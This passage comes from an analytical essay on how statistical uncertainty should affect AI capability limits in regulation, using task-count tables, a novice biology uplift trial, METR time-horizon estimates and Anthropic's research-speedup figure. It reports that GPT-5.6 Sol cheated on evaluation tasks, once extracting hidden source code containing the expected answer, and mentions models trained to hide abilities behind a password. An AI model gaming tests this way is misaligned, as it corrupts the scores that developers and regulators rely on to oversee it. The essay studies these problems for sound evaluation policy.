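| 100 | 13 or fewer | 14 to 27 | 28 or more | about 11% |
| 400 | 66 or fewer (16.5%) | 67 to 93 | 94 or more (23.5%) | about 15% |

With 100 tasks, a developer can count on passing the proof-of-compliance rule only if its model's true rate is little more than half the limit. Using 400 tasks halves the allowance, from 7 percentage points to 3.5. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) proposes a similar allowance for approving factory processes, also inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

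The next table gives the chance of an adverse result with 100 tasks.

| True success rate | Proof of breach (28 or more) | Face value (21 or more) | Proof of compliance (14 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.06% | 7% | 65% |
| 20% | 3% | 44% | 95% |
| 25% | 28% | 85% | 99.8% |

With 400 tasks, the model at 15% fails to prove compliance in only 18% of tests, and the authority can prove a breach by the model at 25% in 77% of tests.

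A developer may need several such results for one safety argument. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) applies a similar three-outcome rule to object detection in cars. It divides the permitted error by the number of results the argument relies on. With five tests, the permitted error for each is 1% instead of 5%, which lowers the highest passing score on 100 tasks from 13 to 10.

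### Related tasks and systematic error

These figures are too optimistic for most real tests, because a model that can do one task can often do similar ones. Suppose the 100 tasks form 20 families of five, and a model always solves either all or none of a family. The test then contains only 20 independent results. A model exactly at the limit has a 21% chance of scoring 13 or less, instead of 4.7%. Only a score of zero would prove compliance, and proving a breach would take at least 40 successes.

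A normal approximation makes this worse. Under it, one success in 20 independent results would count as proof of compliance, although the exact error is 6.9%. *Position* (2025) advises against such approximations for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items.

Real families are less extreme. METR's software tests use 228 tasks from 79 families, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and METR gives large families less weight for this reason. Repeated attempts at the same task cause a similar problem. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluations, cites a finding that the correct standard error can be more than three times the one usually reported. If it is three times as large, 100 attempts contain about as much information as 11 independent tasks. Even failing all 11 would not prove that a model complies,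 because a model at the limit does so 8.6% of the time.

Adding tasks reduces random error but not systematic error. Suppose a model would solve 25% of the tasks with good elicitation but solves only 12% because the testers used poor prompts. The model has a 69% chance of proving compliance with 100 tasks and a 99.7% chance with 400.

### A laboratory trial with novices

A test can also measure what people achieve with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. In the trial, 76 of them could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests.

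The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless substitutes for dangerous material, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%.

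After seeing the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes both no effect and a doubling, so the trial doesn't prove that AI helped or rule out that it doubled the chance of success. The table compares the estimate with three hypothetical limits on this ratio.

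| Hypothetical limit | Proof of breach | Face value | Proof of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help at all) | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 2 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 3 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The width of the interval implies roughly a 13% chance that the true ratio is above 2. If a missed breach is ten times as bad as a wrongful finding, the rule based on Harlan's reasoning is to act when the chance of a breach is above 9%, so a regulator with a limit of 2 should treat the models as over it. The regulator should not do so if the two errors are equally bad.

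The estimate could be too high or too low. The researchers chose the combined analysis after the fact, and a regulator would want them to commit to it beforehand. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, so more skilled users might have got more help. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Counting those steps might give a more precise estimate than counting the few people who finish.

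The trial tested mid-2025 models. GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended, and the results appeared six months after the last session. The trial can't show whether a model released in late 2026 is below the limit, wherever the limit is set.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and a hypothetical 24-hour limit

METR measures how well a model works on its own by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

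The estimate depends on how METR counts those attempts. The table applies a hypothetical limit of 24 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate in hours (95% interval) | Proof of breach | Face value | Proof of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 (5 to 40) | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Left out | 71 (13 to 11,400) | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Counts as success | over 270 (no interval given) | Unclear | Fails | Fails |

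The face-value result changes with the scoring method, while the proof-of-compliance result is the same in every row. Neither extreme scoring method is obviously right, because a model that steals the answer hasn't shown whether it can do the task. Counting cheating as failure produces a lower reading that may understate the model's ability, so a regulator would have to choose the scoring method before the test.

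METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on other scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. That conclusion may well be right, but the time-horizon test contributed little to it. An earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, would pass a 24-hour limit under all three rules, because METR put its horizon between 75 and 350 minutes.

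The test is also weak near 24 hours because METR (2026) had only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of all its tasks, an expert estimated the human time because METR lacked valid timings.

A benchmark may also overstate what a model can do in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is 33 times as long when estimated from benchmarks as it is on OpenAI's real tasks, and 41 times as long as it is on Google's. He extrapolates the benchmark figures from a general capability index, so the ratios are rough. But if a limit doesn't specify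 the kind of task, a developer and a regulator could disagree by far more than any statistical allowance would cover.

### Anthropic's reading just below two

Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a numerical limit, and a model can meet the threshold if the pace of AI progress at least doubles. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also found a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

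METR's later assessment included an estimate of 1.9 from benchmark scores, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Both readings pass if their uncertainty is ignored. But they prove neither a breach nor compliance, so the company would pass under a proof-of-breach rule and fail under a proof-of-compliance rule. Readers of the public statement could not tell that the result was so close. On 5 November, Anthropic promised its own report on where it stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat.

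Some evidence for such estimates comes from surveys. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey had a small sample and coarse questions. A calculated interval doesn't account for such faults.

### A stated margin, as for diabetes drugs

A regulator could copy the FDA's approach and set the largest increase in risk that a developer may fail to rule out. AI evaluation has no agreed margin of this kind. Hong and colleagues note a lack of consensus on how much help to novices is meaningful.

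The choice would determine the size of the trial. Suppose 6% of novices succeed with or without AI. A trial would need about 1,370 people, nine times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for a 90% chance that its 95% interval would exclude a doubling of the success rate. Excluding an increase of 30%, the FDA's stricter margin, would take about 9,600. Running a trial that large for every new model seems impractical, and it might not finish before the developer released the next one.

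A single ratio also wouldn't suit every task. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 55% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, so AI could not have doubled the success rate. Success in a laboratory exercise is also only indirect evidence that somebody could cause a catastrophe, whereas a heart attack is the harm that a drug regulator wants to prevent. A stated margin would still require a developer to state what its test had ruled out, which the phrase "some uncertainty" does not.

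### Duties that begin in the doubtful zone

American workplace rules impose duties on employers once a measurement reaches an "action level", which is often half the legal limit. A similar rule could require an AI developer to run better tests or add safeguards before anyone proves a breach. Anthropic chose to add safeguards at that stage for Claude Opus 4.

Copying the one-half figure would work badly. Under the hypothetical 24-hour limit, the action level would be 12 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's standard reading of 11.3 hours would fall just below that, even though its confidence interval extends to 40 hours. Starting the duties whenever the upper confidence bound exceeds the limit would be safer. An action level at half the limit would also give little warning, because the length of task that leading models can complete has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's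 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Such duties also require test items stable enough for results to be compared over time. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it added 73, removed 15 and updated 53. In November it added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Testers need new tasks when the old ones become too easy, but a model could then cross a trigger because the test had changed. Testers can reduce this problem by running older models on the new tasks.

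Even with stable items, equal steps on the scale may not mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian find that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The progress needed to get from a trigger at half the limit to the limit itself could therefore be small or large, depending on where the limit sits on the scale.

### An allowance that shrinks with severity

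EU food inspectors may subtract less from a reading when a pesticide residue could cause acute harm. With the hypothetical limit of 20% on 100 tasks, an authority that accepted a 25% chance of wrongly finding a breach, rather than 5%, could find one at 24 successes instead of 28. If the developer had to prove compliance, more severe harm would call for more confidence. The highest passing score would fall from 13 at 95% confidence to 10 at 99% and 8 at 99.9%.

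Toxicologists can tell food inspectors roughly what dose is dangerous, but AI evaluators have no comparable way to relate scores to harm. A model that solves 25% of the tasks instead of 20% may be no more useful to an attacker, or it may now be able to do the one step that attackers couldn't. A regulator could still rank kinds of harm and require more confidence for biological weapons than for minor fraud. It would have to set those confidence levels before testing, so that neither a developer nor an official could choose them after seeing the score.

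The pesticide version also has a drawback for catastrophic risks, because the authority can act only if the reading is above the limit. At 17 successes out of 100 it could not act, however severe the possible harm.

### A published cap on uncertainty

Anti-doping and food laboratories may not use a method whose uncertainty exceeds a published maximum. AI evaluators could adopt such a cap for random error now. At a true success rate of 20%, the standard uncertainty is 4 percentage points with 100 independent tasks and 2 points with 400, so a cap of 2 points would require at least 400 tasks.

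A cap on systematic error is much harder because AI evaluation lacks reference standards. A food laboratory can check its method on a sample with a known amount of lead, but no AI model's full dangerous ability is known. The closest substitutes are the models that Greenblatt and colleagues trained to hide an ability behind a password. Failing to recover that ability shows that the testers' elicitation isn't good enough, but testers who recover it may still miss an ability that nobody planted.

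Developers don't have a common scale either. OpenAI has proposed comparing models by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports the idea but points out that the measure covers only the first stage of training and that the score also depends on the training data and how text is divided into units. Perplexity might help outsiders follow general progress, but it wouldn't show whether a model was below a limit for biological weapons.

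WADA's method of estimating uncertainty is easier to adopt. Several evaluators could test the same model without seeing each other's results, and a regulator could publish how far the results differed. The spread would reflect differences in prompting and scoring that a single evaluator's interval leaves out, but not mistakes that all the evaluators made.

A cap on the width of the interval also needs a rule for cases where no test meets it. The interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 5 to 40 hours, would probably exceed any useful cap. Without a valid reading, the model would pass under a rule that requires proof of a breach and fail under one that requires proof of compliance.

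### Proof of breach when the penalty is a fine

There is a good case for requiring an authority to prove a breach before it fines a developer for releasing a model over the limit. A fine punishes past conduct and does not itself restrict the model. If a developer could be fined for failing to prove compliance, one whose model truly solved 15% of the tasks, below the hypothetical limit of 20%, would have a 65% chance of being fined after a 100-task test. If the authority had to prove a breach, the chance would be 0.06%.

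Fines for doubtful readings would also discourage honest testing. A developer that expected a fine for any score from 14 to 27 would have reason to avoid demanding tests or keep the results private. If the same score led only to added safeguards, the developer would lose less by reporting it.

Proving that an AI model breaches a limit is also easier than it may sound, because one verified success shows that the model can do a task, and an authority with access to the model could look for successes itself.

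The objection is that many breaches would go unpunished. With 100 tasks, the authority would miss a model whose true rate is 25% about 72% of the time, and a developer could benefit from a small or noisy test. But the authority could also fine a developer for skipping a required test, hiding a result or failing to add safeguards after a doubtful one. It could prove those breaches from the developer's records without establishing what the model can do.
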